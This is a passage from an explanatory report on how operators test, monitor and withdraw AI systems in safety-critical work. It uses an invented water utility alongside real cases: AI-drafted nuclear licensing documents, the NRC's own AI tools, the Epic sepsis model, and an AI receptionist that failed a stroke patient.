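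A utility can look for common causes of failure by listing what each safeguard depends on, including documents, sensors, power, networks, suppliers and people. It can then look more closely at anything that appears on more than one list.

### One supplier beneath many operators

The same reasoning applies to a whole industry. Suppose 50 utilities each have an assistant that is unavailable for 9 hours a year. If the failures are independent, any two particular utilities will both be without their assistants for only about half a minute a year. If all 50 assistants run on the same cloud, they may all fail for the same 9 hours. Each utility's own log would look the same in both cases, so it wouldn't reveal the problem.

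In October 2025, an AWS failure lasted 15 hours and disrupted ChatGPT, according to Jacobs. The Standard lists Reddit, Roblox and Snapchat among the other services affected. An operator who bought an AI system from one company could have lost access to it because of a fault at another company not named in the contract.

A shared model's wrong answers can spread unnoticed, as they could through the nuclear industry's NIVA, whereas losing the assistant is obvious. Utilities often borrow staff and equipment from neighbours in an emergency, but they might struggle to help one another if they had all received the same bad instructions for isolating a pump.

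A second assistant from another company may not help, because both products may use the same model or cloud. CISA and its partners advise operators to ask where suppliers host their models, and whether a product can run on site without a constant connection. But a large cloud provider may well have fewer outages than a small utility's own server, and a supplier can correct an error for all its customers at once. Utilities can keep these advantages if they also have a fallback that doesn't need the supplier.

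### A network that repairs itself

*Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (Malik, 2026) describes a system that combines many of these measures. Malik works at Microsoft Azure, a rival of AWS. The system uses AI agents to diagnose and repair faults, such as a failed router, in a large cloud network. Before each repair, fixed checks test the plan, estimate how many services it could disrupt, and pass the case to a person if the number is too high. The software saves a device's settings before changing them and restores them if the repair fails. Agents gain authority over a type of fault after a period of good results and lose it automatically if failures increase.

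Malik reports that the system resolves more than 90% of incidents in well-understood categories without a person, in minutes instead of hours. Malik also reports unnecessary repairs in less than 5% of cases, none of which affected customers, and "zero critical incidents". The design is careful, but these results are hard to weigh because Malik reports no outside check of them and doesn't give the number of incidents handled. If the system handled only 300 without serious harm, the formula for clean answers would show only that such harm occurs less than about once in 100 repairs.

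The definitions also leave gaps. The rules for giving agents more authority define a false positive as an action that was "unnecessary or incorrect", but the reported rate of under 5% counts only unnecessary actions. A wrong repair to a real fault would therefore be left out. Malik uses "zero critical incidents" to mean that no potentially harmful action reached the live network "without appropriate verification", so an action that passed verification and then did harm might not count.

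For critical decisions, the system requires agreement between "multiple independent model invocations". If these are repeated runs of one model, the check misses any error that the model repeats, just as asking the utility's assistant the same question several times would.

Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found fairly strong evidence for AI that reads network data and diagnoses faults, but much less complete evidence for AI that changes the network. Malik's system changes the network, so claims about it need more support than claims about a diagnostic tool would. Its safety also depends on every action being reversible. That requirement is reasonable for a router, because the software can restore its old settings in seconds, but a water utility can't take back a chlorine dose that people have already drunk.

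## Making the safety case and having it challenged

The invented utility now has an error rate for its assistant, a catch rate for its staff and a rule check behind them. Somebody has to combine these into a written argument for putting the assistant into service, so that an outsider can check it for flaws. Many industries require a structured argument of this kind, called a safety case. Guerra and Khlaaf define it as applying to a specific use in a defined environment. British nuclear operators have to produce one, while American applicants write a safety analysis report.

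A safety case starts with a claim that a test could show to be false. "The assistant is safe" is useless because it is too vague to test. The writers give an argument for why the evidence supports the claim and list their assumptions. They should also list the known reasons for doubting the claim, called defeaters, and reply to each one.

### A case that fails

Suppose the utility has installed the supplier's better model, which gives 50 wrong answers a month, and wants to keep using it for questions about pumps and parts. The table is a shortened version of the utility's safety case.

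| Part | The utility's entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | Staff act on no more than one wrong answer a month |
| Argument | The model gives 50 wrong answers a month, staff miss 20% of them, and the rule check misses 5% of the rest, which leaves 0.5 |
| Evidence for the 50 | The new model got 50 of 10,000 test questions wrong |
| Evidence for the 20% | Staff caught 80 of 100 planted errors while the old model was in use |
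| Evidence for the 5% | The rule check stopped 190 of 200 wrong answers that staff had accepted |
| Assumptions | The pumps, manuals and model version stay the same, and software blocks questions about chlorine |
| First doubt, with reply | The table of limits may repeat mistakes in the manuals. Engineers have refilled it from the plates on the pumps |
| Second doubt, with reply | Staff may check less carefully now that the assistant is seldom wrong. Managers have put up a notice reminding them to check |

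The total is half the target, and every number comes from a test. The case still fails, because staff took the planted-error test when the assistant was wrong four times as often, and they may check less carefully now that errors are rarer. If they now miss 60% of errors, they will act on 1.5 wrong answers a month, which is above the target. Sending staff a notice doesn't resolve this doubt, since instructions don't stop people from becoming complacent. The utility meets its target only if staff catch at least 60% of the new model's errors, and it has no evidence that they do.

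Repeating the planted-error test with the new model would repair the case. If staff caught 75 of 100 errors, the 95% interval would run from about 65% to 83%, which is high enough. An outsider could spot this gap because the managers had written down where each number came from, instead of just stating that trained staff check every answer.

People who want a system approved are badly placed to think of reasons against it, so someone outside the project should add to the list of doubts. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The danger was missing from the aircraft's recently completed safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the people responsible had assumed an aircraft with a 30-year record was safe anyway and had treated the case as paperwork.

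### York's method for machine learning

A safety case for a machine-learning model needs extra steps because nobody writes the model's behaviour line by line. In 2021 a team at the University of York published a method called AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems). Engineers write the matching part of the safety case as they work through each of its six stages. The examples in the table are for an invented model that predicts pump failures from vibration readings.

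| Stage | What the engineers do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Describe the system, its surroundings and the safety requirement that the model has to meet | Crews need seven days' warning of a failure that could burst a pump casing |
| 2. Safety requirements | Turn that into measurable requirements for performance and robustness | Miss at most 1 in 100 such failures, even with noisy readings |
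| 3. Data management | Decide what the data must cover, and keep separate sets for training and testing | Records from every type of pump, with enough real failures |
| 4. Model learning | Train several models, choose one and record why | A simpler model wins because it misses fewer failures on old pumps |
| 5. Verification | Test the chosen model on data its developers have not used | An engineer from outside the team tests it on another site's failures |
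| 6. Deployment | Install the model, test it with the rest of the system and watch for broken assumptions | An alert sounds if readings leave the range in the training data |

The York team designed its method mainly for models that learn from labelled examples and then stay fixed, so a general-purpose language model fits it poorly. At stage 2, nobody can list the right output for every question an operator might ask. The supplier carries out most of stages 3 and 4, using a huge collection of text that the utility can't inspect. Stage 5 needs test material the model hasn't seen, but the model may have trained on anything published online. *From Safety Documentation to Safety Knowledge Support* (Gangopadhyay, Adler and colleagues, 2026), a review of 90 papers on language models in safety engineering, points out this risk.

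The utility can still apply stages 1, 2, 5 and 6 to a fixed version of its assistant and a limited set of questions. It should state in the safety case that it has little evidence about how the supplier trained the model, and compensate with more testing.

International standards offer less help. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508, the standard that sets the SIL bands, advises against using AI to correct faults at SIL 2 and above. In January 2024 the standards bodies ISO and IEC published TR 5469, a technical report on AI and functional safety. It sorts AI into three classes: AI that engineers can assure with existing safety standards, AI that needs extra measures, and AI for which no adequate measures are known. It also distinguishes AI that performs a safety function from AI that can only affect one indirectly.

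A technical report describes good practice but sets no requirements, so a supplier can't comply with it as it can with IEC 61508. In 2025, ISO and IEC were drafting TS 22440, a specification that would set requirements. If a supplier cites TS 22440, the buyer should ask which part the supplier means and whether that part has been published or is still a draft.

### 208 pages in one day

In nuclear licensing, AI has begun to write parts of the safety argument. A developer who wants to demonstrate a reactor under the US Department of Energy's authority needs a documented safety analysis. To sell electricity commercially, the developer normally also needs an NRC licence, which requires a separate set of documents. On 26 March 2026 the Department of Energy (2026) announced that an AI tool had converted a preliminary documented safety analysis into text for the NRC documents.

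Everstar's AI tool, Gordian, produced the 208-page chapter 5 of a reactor licence application in one day, according to Nuclear News' *The DOE's plan for AI in NRC licensing* (2026). The Department of Energy says this job normally takes a team four to six weeks. The reactor was a generic gas-cooled design that a government research centre uses as an example. Experts had written the three safety analyses that Gordian worked from, and instructions that made it cite a source for its statements and check its own work.

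The department says "an expert" then evaluated the text for accuracy, missing information, consistency, grammar and structure, and found quality, rigour and depth. A department spokesperson told Nuclear News that a reviewer had called it "consistent with what would be expected of a Revision 0 document", meaning a first draft. Neither statement includes how many errors the expert found or how long the review took.

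The missing review time also affects the efficiency claim. If an expert needed 20 minutes to compare each page with its sources, checking 208 pages would take about 70 hours, or nearly two working weeks. That would still be a good saving on four to six weeks of a team's work, but it is much longer than one day.

The spokesperson did disclose one weakness, saying that Gordian needed refinement in telling a parameter's safety limit from its operating range. Suppose a pump normally runs at 4 to 5 bar and must never exceed 6. If a licence document gives 6 as the top of the normal range, operators could run the pump at 6 all day with no margin left. The source contains both the range and the limit, so a reviewer who only checks that a 6 appears there would approve the sentence.

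The department plans to develop a scoring scheme for Gordian, which could eventually provide an error rate. It also plans a "reviewing agent", a second AI system that would check whether documents are ready to submit. *They're Using AI to License Reactors. Is Anyone Accounting for the AI?* says this demonstration was probably fine because a human expert read the output. But the essay raises the question of how an NRC reviewer could later find out which version of a model wrote a given page, or whether anyone had changed the tool's settings since. An applicant could easily answer both questions by keeping a log, which it would need anyway to trace other pages with the same mistake.

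### Errors in another draft

A separate trial at Idaho National Laboratory, a partner in the Gordian demonstration, gives a better idea of what can go wrong. *Evaluation of AI-Enabled Digital Documented Safety Analysis* (Sinha Roy, Sandhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of an unfinished Microsoft tool to draft one chapter of a safety analysis from design documents. The tool ran on GPT-4o, a model from May 2024 that was old by then.

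The design limited leakage from the containment building to 5,500 cubic centimetres a second, but the tool wrote 10,500, which none of the sources supported. If nobody had noticed, the building could have leaked nearly twice as much as the design allowed and still passed its test. The tool also described emergency cooling and boric acid systems from other kinds of reactor. One reviewer objected to a stated power of 600 megawatts, because the facility was for reactors of up to 20 megawatts.

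An expert would probably notice the 600 megawatts at once. The leak rate is more worrying because it has the right units and a believable size, so a reviewer has to look it up to know it is wrong.

Newer models did better when the researchers gave them one section to write. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both got the leak rate right and scored 5 out of 5 for factual correctness, compared with 2 for the Microsoft tool. But GPT-5.2 left out the reactor protection system, which shuts the reactor down when something goes wrong. A score for one section also doesn't show how often a model would make errors across a whole application.

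The specialists who reviewed the chapter estimated that starting from the AI draft could save about half the usual writing time, but nobody timed the work with and without it. Yet later in their report, Sinha Roy and colleagues call the 50% reduction "demonstrated" and use it as a reason to start using the tool on active projects. They acknowledge that no objective standard exists for judging AI-written nuclear documents and recommend developing one that would measure how common hallucinations are.

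### The argument that writing is how people learn the risks

Guerra and Khlaaf objected to such projects in November 2025. They argue that licensing exists so that the people responsible for a reactor understand and control its risks, and that the documents are a means to that end. British regulators explicitly require operators to demonstrate "effective understanding and control" of the hazards. An engineer who has to explain in writing why a pump failure won't damage the fuel may discover that she can't, and then the design has to change. If software writes the explanation, the company may get its document without anyone discovering the problem.

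They add that language models produce convincing text with subtle errors, and that reviewers tend to trust it. They say that reviewing the text carefully enough to overcome that tendency would probably take longer than writing the document without AI. They also cite a 2025 NASA report by Mallory Graydon and Sarah Lehman, who found no substantiated evidence that language models can write sound safety arguments. Graydon and Lehman warned that automation changes the work people do, and that the change "might set the human up to fail".

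Some of this evidence is dated. Guerra and Khlaaf cite a test in which GPT-4o correctly answered fewer than half of a set of factual questions, but the Idaho comparison shows that newer models can do much better. Guerra and Khlaaf's prediction about review time draws on an experiment in which AI tools from early 2025 made experienced programmers 19% slower. The Idaho specialists expected to save time, although that was also an estimate. The argument about understanding is harder to dismiss because it would apply even if the AI made few mistakes.

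Supporters of AI drafting can reply that Gordian's job was clerical, because experts had already analysed the reactor's hazards. An engineer who spends five weeks reformatting that analysis may learn very little about the reactor. The Energy Department describes its approach as "experts design, AI accelerates, and experts validate", and wants to move experts from drafting to review. The Nimrod case also shows that people can write a safety case by hand without understanding the danger.

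This kind of conversion is likely to become more common. In 2026 the NRC finalised a rule that lets commercial applicants reuse analysis and test data from Energy and Defense Department reactor projects, according to FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD*. But some commenters said that those departments accept different levels of risk than the NRC does. If so, the person converting a document needs engineering judgment to decide whether the old analysis is good enough under the NRC's rules. Telling a safety limit from an operating range also takes engineering judgment.

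The reply also applies only to conversion. Nuclear News reports that the department's longer-term plans include using the same approach to write the preliminary safety analyses, and the Idaho trial has already tried this for one chapter. Sinha Roy and colleagues present it as a further benefit that their project team had no nuclear safety specialists, which Guerra and Khlaaf would see as an example of the problem.

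### How to settle it

One side expects experts to find more errors than before because AI drafting frees them to check more carefully, while the other expects them to find fewer because it removes the work through which they get to know the plant. Deliberately inserting errors, as the invented utility does with its staff, would show which side is right.

Researchers could plant errors in a set of safety documents, for example by making two reports give different leak limits. One team would turn the documents into licence text by hand, with the usual reviews. Another would use the AI tool and have experts review its draft. Someone outside both teams would then count the planted errors left in each final version.

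One set of errors has to go into the source documents, because a human author may notice a contradiction while writing, before any reviewer sees the draft. An experiment that planted errors only in finished drafts would not count those catches and would make the older method look worse than it is. A second set, copied from mistakes such AI tools have made, should go into the AI draft. Experts would review that draft alongside human drafts containing typical human mistakes, so that each method is tested on the kinds of errors it produces.

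The researchers would need about 290 planted errors for each method to distinguish a catch rate of 80% from one of 70%. That is more than one per page Gordian wrote, so they would need to spread the errors over several applications. They should also record the total hours and afterwards have both teams answer questions without the documents, such as what protects the fuel if coolant stops flowing.

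If both methods left the same number of errors and both teams could answer the questions, Guerra and Khlaaf's objection would be much weaker for conversion work. If the AI method left more errors, then some of the weeks it saved were weeks people had spent finding mistakes. Graydon and Lehman found no studies of how automation affects people who supervise this kind of work. Gangopadhyay and colleagues, whose search ran to May 2026, still list weak evaluation and an unclear role for the human expert among the field's main gaps.

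### The regulator's own use of AI

The NRC is using AI in its own work too. In August 2025 it launched SimplifAI, a chatbot that answers staff questions from NRC documents. Most of its other AI projects were still pilots in March 2026, according to FedScoop's *NRC uses more AI than its inventory suggests* (2026). The NRC has tried its own generative AI tool on an application for a new enrichment plant, and its staff use Microsoft's Copilot Chat to help with licensing reviews. Its plans for 2026 include a pilot of AI agents, according to NRC slides.

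Basia Sall, the NRC's chief data officer, says this is already making reviews faster (Graham, 2026, *Artificial intelligence is cutting months off nuclear licensing review times, official says*). The NRC has also cut its estimates of review time and effort by at least 15%. However, it describes that cut together with a change that has staff draft their safety evaluations earlier, so the 15% does not measure what AI has saved.

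The NRC is under heavy pressure to speed up. A presidential order of May 2025 gives it 18 months to decide on an application for a new reactor. In *AI Application for Accelerating NRC Licensing Reviews*, Dave (2026) contrasts that limit with his figures for NuScale's small reactor around 2020, seven years and $500 million, and sets a goal of $10 million. He analyzed more than 1,200 documents and found that exchanges of information, such as the NRC's requests and audits, dominate its dealings with applicants. Some of those exchanges are surely requests for missing material, which AI could help applicants supply at the start. In others, the regulator is challenging the safety argument, and cutting those would save time by reducing scrutiny.

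The NRC's stated safeguards rely mostly on its staff. Caroline Carusone, its chief AI officer, wants employees to know how to validate AI output, how to challenge it and when human judgment must prevail, according to FedScoop's *NRC to reformulate its AI strategy amid OCIO reorg, other changes*. She also said the agency must not compromise the quality or independence of its decisions. But the successes she hopes to report in a year are an inspector who spends less time on administration, a reviewer who finds information faster and a newer employee who can draw on decades of institutional knowledge. None of these would show whether reviewers were finding fewer errors, since a review could finish sooner and still miss a wrong leak rate.

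### When both sides share a blind spot

An outside reviewer is useful largely because she makes different mistakes from the author. That advantage shrinks if both rely on similar AI models. SimplifAI runs on an OpenAI model, and so did the drafting tool in the Idaho trial. The Energy Department does not name the model behind Gordian. Argonne and Idaho, the two national laboratories in the Gordian demonstration, are also working on Dave's project to speed up NRC reviews, with Energy Department funding. Axios' *AI-nuclear partnership aims to streamline licensing* (2025) reports that Atomic Canyon, which helps reactor owners with compliance, partnered with a national laboratory to "automate aspects of the review process".

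Suppose an application contains 100 errors. The applicant's experts miss 20% of them, and the NRC's reviewers miss 20% of those, so 4 remain. If both sides rely on AI tools that miss the same 10 errors, and the people don't catch them either, those 10 remain along with about 4 of the other 90, for a total of about 14. This is a common-cause failure of two safeguards, the applicant's review and the NRC's.

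Some overlap is unavoidable, since applicants and regulators have always learned from the same textbooks and used the same engineering codes. The NRC could reduce it by asking applicants to declare which model they used and choosing a different one for its own review. The NRC has been testing models from OpenAI and Google, so it may well have more than one to choose from. A different model would not help if both models read a source document that contained an error, which is one reason for some reviewers to work without AI.

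AI can also help challenge a safety case. Several of the papers that Gangopadhyay and colleagues reviewed use language models to look for defeaters. A bad objection does little harm, because an expert can discard it in a minute. But people may stop looking for objections of their own, which is dangerous because the reviewed studies also found that models miss rare hazards. Graydon and Lehman doubted that a model trained to produce similar-sounding text would come up with objections based on new knowledge about how safety arguments fail.

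Experienced reviewers are usually the ones who can spot what the software misses, and the NRC has been losing them. FedScoop describes above-normal departures and a 2027 budget proposal that would cut nearly 200 more full-time employees. NRC commissioner Bradley Crowell told Congress in May 2026 that the agency had lost its "very senior, most experienced folks" and that interns and fellows would replace them. If the new reviewers missed 40% of errors instead of 20%, 8 of the 100 errors would go undetected even without a shared blind spot, and about 17 with one.

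The NRC denies that it is giving up its independence. When it finalised the rule on reusing other departments' data, it said the rule does not transfer its functions to another agency or let it skip an independent review. It also added a subsection confirming that safety standards stay the same. This is a serious legal answer to critics who feared a formal bypass. But Crowell's concern is that reviewers with full authority to reject a safety argument may lack the experience to see what is wrong with it. The NRC could test this by planting errors in old applications and comparing how many its new and veteran reviewers find, with and without SimplifAI.

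## Running a trial, watching for decline and withdrawing the system

A safety case is a prediction about how a system will behave once people rely on it. A staged trial tests that prediction while mistakes still do little harm, and gives the operator several chances to stop. CISA and its partners suggest testing the system on increasingly realistic equipment as it matures, before it goes live.

The table shows how the invented water utility could introduce its assistant for questions about pumps and parts, with a target of at most one escaped error a month.

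| Stage | Start only if | Stop if |
|---|---|---|
| Test on past records | Managers have written down the target, the model version and what counts as an error | More than 2% of answers are wrong, or nobody can explain a dangerous one |
| Shadow running | The assistant passed on past records, and the log works | The error rate on live questions is clearly higher than on past ones |
| Limited use, every answer checked | The live error rate and the staff's measured catch rate together meet the target | Four errors escape in a month, or one that could have injured someone |
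| Limited use, one answer in ten checked | About 30,000 checked answers contain no escaped error | The sample contains two escaped errors in a month, or one dangerous one |
| Full use | Six months of sampling have passed without a stop, and staff can still work without the assistant | The same limits are reached, or staff fail a drill |

Shadow running means operating an AI system on live data while nobody acts on its output. The utility's operators would keep using the manuals while software sent a copy of each question to the assistant and stored the answer for experts to mark. This shows how often the assistant is wrong on real questions, but not how many of its errors the operators would catch, because they never see the answers.

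The third stage is the run of about 30,000 checked answers that the target requires. If only one of the utility's five sites took part, it would supply about 2,000 answers a month, so the run would take 15 months. If staff at all five sites took part but asked only about pumps and parts, it would take three months. Checking costs about $50,000 a month, most of the $60,000 saving, so managers will be tempted to shorten this stage. A month with one, two or three escaped errors is a reason to continue this stage rather than stop or move on.

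An AI system that changes equipment needs to be tried in smaller steps. Bilal and colleagues set requirements for introducing and undoing changes at each level of an agent's authority. In their computer network example, a change goes to a small part of the system first, with triggers that reverse it if something goes wrong. A water utility could likewise try a new pumping schedule on one pump before applying it to twenty.

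### The Epic sepsis model

Hundreds of US hospitals adopted a warning model for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, before independent researchers had adequately tested it. Epic Systems, which sells software for electronic patient records, released the model in 2018. It scored each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes so that staff could start treatment sooner.

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) compared the model's scores with patients' outcomes at the University of Michigan's hospitals between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the 38,455 hospital stays examined. With the alert set at a score of 6, the model missed 1,709 of those cases (67%), even though it raised alerts in 6,971 stays (18%). Only about one in eight of the flagged stays involved sepsis.

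Some of the correct alerts also came too late to help, because doctors had already begun treatment. The model identified 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics on time, or one for every 38 hospital stays it flagged.

Given one patient with sepsis and one without, Epic's sepsis model scored the patient with sepsis higher 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%. Epic disputed the study, according to Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. One of the researchers said Epic's analysis wasn't wrong but used a different definition of sepsis, based on billing codes alone, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. Outside tests of the model have given results from 47% to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic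 Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies and found a figure of 65%.

A month of local shadow running would have exposed the problem before any nurse was asked to respond to an alert. Michigan had about 240 sepsis cases in a typical month, and at the rate the researchers found, the model would have missed about 160 of them. With 240 cases, the 95% interval for the share missed runs from about 61% to 73%, so even the low end is more than half. The model would also have flagged about 650 stays that month, only about 80 of them correctly.

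In 2022, Epic released a revised sepsis model that each hospital can adjust using its own records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems. It did better than the original at every site, and 82% to 92% of the time it ranked a patient with sepsis above one who didn't have it. But when the researchers set it to catch 60% of cases, only 13% to 26% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

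The score threshold needed to catch 60% of sepsis cases ranged from 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory, in Georgia. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold, it would have missed many more cases. The 60% excludes patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because the model's scores are unreliable then. These patients made up 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan, so the model would have caught only about 42% of all cases there.

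Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the north-eastern US, ran the revised model in shadow before deciding whether to use it. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes how the group's nine hospitals stored the scores from March to August 2024 without showing them to clinicians. At the setting that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, the model caught 82% of cases, typically 3.4 hours ahead. It would have flagged about 250 visits a day across the group, and about 29 of those involved sepsis.

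The group learned this without exposing a patient to a false alarm. It also found that the number of sepsis cases depended heavily on the definition. Three common definitions gave 2,366, 3,881 and 5,832 cases in the same visits. Dutta and colleagues caution that good scores in shadow running don't prove that patients will benefit, because the benefit depends on what staff do with the warnings.

### Why silence isn't evidence

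The utility can't count errors later unless it keeps the right records from the first day. Each entry in the log should contain:

- the question in its original wording, the full answer and the time
- the version of the model, and the passages it used, with their edition
- whether the operator accepted, changed or rejected the answer
- any later correction, and what happened as a result.

CISA and its partners also advise logging the AI system under its own identity, separate from those of people and other machines. Otherwise, an investigator may not be able to tell whether a person or the AI system changed a setting.

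People complain only about errors they notice, so an absence of complaints doesn't show that a system works, though managers often treat it as a sign that it does. Of the original assistant's 200 wrong answers a month, staff catch 160 and miss 40, and only the 160 can lead to complaints. If staff become less careful and catch 120, the number they miss doubles to 80, but complaints will probably fall by a quarter, and a manager who watched only complaints would think the assistant had improved.

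A nurse at a hospital in Chattanooga, Tennessee, stole leftover fentanyl for months, sometimes daily, and Sentri7, the hospital's AI software for detecting missing drugs, failed to raise alarms. HealthDay's *At A Tennessee Hospital, Nurse Stole Fentanyl And AI Missed It* (2026) reports this from a state nursing board's order. Colleagues noticed that he was slurring his words and struggling to stay awake. One specialist asked whether the hospital had used the software wrongly, and its maker said it remained confident in the product. In either case, the hospital could not tell from the lack of alarms whether drugs were being stolen. It could have tested the software by entering a few invented discrepancies and seeing whether they were flagged.

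Staff surveys don't fill the gap in information about AI errors. ECRI (2026), a patient safety organisation, asked 124 people whether they had met a wrong or misleading AI output in the past year. Of these, 31% said they had, 34% said they had not and 35% were unsure. The survey is small, but most respondents were quality, safety and risk managers, whose job includes knowing about such errors.

### A stop rule for the utility

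The utility should decide before the trial how many escaped errors will make it suspend the assistant. It has said it will accept one a month on average, but an assistant that exactly meets this target will have some months with none and others with two or three. If the errors occur independently, the chance of exactly k in a month is

e⁻¹ / k!

This gives a 36.8% chance of no errors in a month, 36.8% of one, 18.4% of two and 6.1% of three. If the true rate were one a month, four or more would occur in only 1.9% of months. Four errors are therefore good evidence that the true rate is higher, so the utility suspends the assistant when the fourth appears. The original assistant, with 40 escaped errors a month, would reach that limit in about three days.

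A lower limit stops a bad assistant sooner but also stops a good one more often. The table compares three limits, assuming the utility finds all escaped errors and counts them at the end of each month.

| Errors in a month that trigger a stop | False stops, if the true rate stays at one a month | Average time to stop, if the rate rises to three a month | Errors that escape before the stop |
|---|---|---|---|
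| 3 | About one a year | 1.7 months | 5 |
| 4 | One in 4 years | 2.8 months | 8 or 9 |
| 5 | One in 23 years | 5.4 months | 16 |

A two-week suspension postpones about $30,000 of savings. With a limit of three, the utility would lose nearly that much every year to false stops, and managers might learn to ignore the rule. A limit of five would almost never cause a false stop, but compared with a limit of four, it would let through about eight more errors before the utility noticed that the error rate had tripled. Four is a reasonable compromise for questions about pumps and parts. For an error that could injure someone, the limit should be one, because waiting for stronger statistical evidence would allow more such errors.

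Errors may also cluster. If four operators ask about the same pump in a week and all act on the same wrong figure, the cause may be one incorrect page. The utility should still suspend the assistant, since four people have acted on wrong information, but it may be able to correct the page and restart it within a day.

The rule becomes much weaker once the utility checks only one answer in ten. At the permitted rate, the sample will contain an escaped error about one month in ten, so the limit has to fall to two. If the true rate then rose to three escaped errors a month, the sample would contain two or more of them in less than 4% of months, and the utility would take more than two years on average to stop. If the rate returned to 40 a month, the utility would probably stop within a month. A 10% sample can therefore detect a collapse, but the utility needs other ways to notice a modest decline.

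### What makes a working system decline

An assistant that passes its trial can still become less reliable as its software, documents or surroundings change. An update also makes the earlier test results out of date.

| Cause | At the invented utility | How the utility can detect it |
|---|---|---|
| Changed equipment | Crews install ten pumps from a new manufacturer | Count the questions about equipment that isn't in the test set |
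| Changed documents | A new manual lowers a pressure limit, but the old edition stays in the search | Ask the test questions again after every change, with reference answers from the new manual |
| Supplier update | The supplier replaces the model overnight | Record the model version with each answer, and repeat a fixed set of questions every day |
| Less careful staff | Operators stop opening the manual after months of right answers | Plant errors every six months |

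The utility needs all of these checks because each can miss problems. Repeating old questions won't reveal a problem with new pumps that the questions don't cover. Checking the version number won't reveal a change to the model's instructions if the supplier keeps the same number.

Operators can detect some signs of trouble without having an expert mark answers. CISA and its partners suggest statistical process control, a method from manufacturing that raises an alarm when a measurement leaves its normal range. If the assistant usually declines 5% of about 2,300 questions a week, chance alone would rarely push the weekly rate above 6.4%, so a week at 9% means something has changed. The cause may be harmless, but someone should look for it that day.

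Hospitals can monitor a sepsis model more easily, because they eventually learn which patients had sepsis. Dutta and colleagues recalculated the model's accuracy every week of the shadow run and found no decline, but 24 weeks with an unchanged model is a fairly weak test.

Monitoring is harder once people act on a system's output. The 2026 study by Wong and colleagues identified sepsis partly by whether doctors had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alert might prompt a doctor to order both for a patient without sepsis, which could make a false alarm look correct. The researchers found no significant change in the rate of sepsis after the new model came into use, so the effect was probably small. Shadow running avoids this problem because doctors don't see the alerts.

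### Withdrawing a system

A doctors' surgery in South Yorkshire dropped its AI receptionist after it failed to understand a stroke patient's speech and she moved to another surgery, according to The Next Web's *AI receptionists seem like a dangerous idea*. Healthwatch, a patients' watchdog, found that the system had trouble with regional accents and speech impediments. NHS rules had required surgeries to identify and meet patients' communication needs since 2016, so the problem was foreseeable. A few dozen test calls from people with speech difficulties would probably have revealed the problem before the system answered a real patient.

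Nebraska Medicine, a US health system, piloted an AI tool for its cancer registry, a database of patients' diagnoses and treatment. It ended the pilot after accuracy levelled off near 80%, according to *The pilot we killed* (Bruce, 2026). If that means one entry in five was wrong, staff would have had to check every entry, losing much of the time the tool saved. A system is easiest to withdraw during a pilot, because the old method is still running.

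Bruce (2026), in *8 healthcare AI tools CIOs regret buying*, reports that hospitals have dropped AI tools for reasons other than errors, either because patients ignored them or because Epic's own software made them redundant.

Withdrawal is much harder when people depend on the system. Wong and colleagues would ideally have run both versions of the sepsis model silently in their 2026 study, but could not because "study sites were dependent on these models for clinical care". The hospitals could switch from one model to the other but could not go without both for long enough to test them properly. In August 2025, four years after the Michigan study, Epic reported that more than 100 organisations still used the original model.

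The invented utility could end up in the same position. Without the assistant, its operators would spend another 1,000 hours a month looking things up, equivalent to about six full-time jobs. If the utility has also left two posts empty, it can't suspend the assistant on the day of the fourth error, even if its rule requires it to. It would have to keep using an assistant it knows is failing while it hires and trains people. The remaining operators may also be slower with the manuals than they used to be, since skills can fade without practice.

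A timed drill shows whether the utility can still withdraw the assistant. Before installing it, the utility gives operators 30 questions from its records, including some urgent ones, and notes how long they take and how many they get right. It then switches the assistant off for a shift every three months and repeats the drill with new questions of similar difficulty. It should set the pass mark in advance, such as finding nine out of ten urgent figures within ten minutes. If operators fail, the utility should give them more days without the assistant and put off any plan to extend its use.

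Drills work only if enough people remain to do the job by hand. The utility should keep the two posts filled during the trial and set a minimum number of operators on each shift who have recently passed a drill. It also needs a list of everything that uses the assistant's output, as CISA and its partners recommend. The list would show, for example, that a maintenance schedule will stop updating when the assistant is off.

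The contract with the supplier matters as much as the staffing. Besides the right to switch off AI features and to stay on a tested version, the utility should ask for notice of every update and a copy of its own logs if the contract ends. CISA and its partners add that a supplier should disclose any sign that its AI can give improper advice. The utility will get these terms more easily before signing than after depending on the system for two years. Bruce (2026), in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*, reports that some health systems now design the off switch before an AI tool launches. The utility should test its own switch in the first drill, at a quiet time and with the supplier on the phone.

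## Who can require proof, and where the rules leave gaps

The fictional water utility has tested its assistant because its managers chose to. Whether anyone could make a less careful utility do the same depends on the country, the industry and what the AI system is for.

| Authority | What it can require before use | From whom | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU: AI Act, high-risk rules | Risk management, documentation, declared accuracy, human oversight | Mainly the supplier, partly the operator | From 2 December 2027 |
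| EU: AI Act, general rules | Steps to improve staff's knowledge of AI | Suppliers and operators | February 2025, in a weaker form since July 2026 |
| US: Homeland Security and NIST frameworks | Nothing, because they are voluntary | Nobody | Not applicable |
| US: grid reliability standards | Safe operation of the grid, whatever tools the operator uses | Grid companies | 2007 |
| US: Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | Approval of an aircraft's design, including its software | Manufacturers | Long before modern AI |
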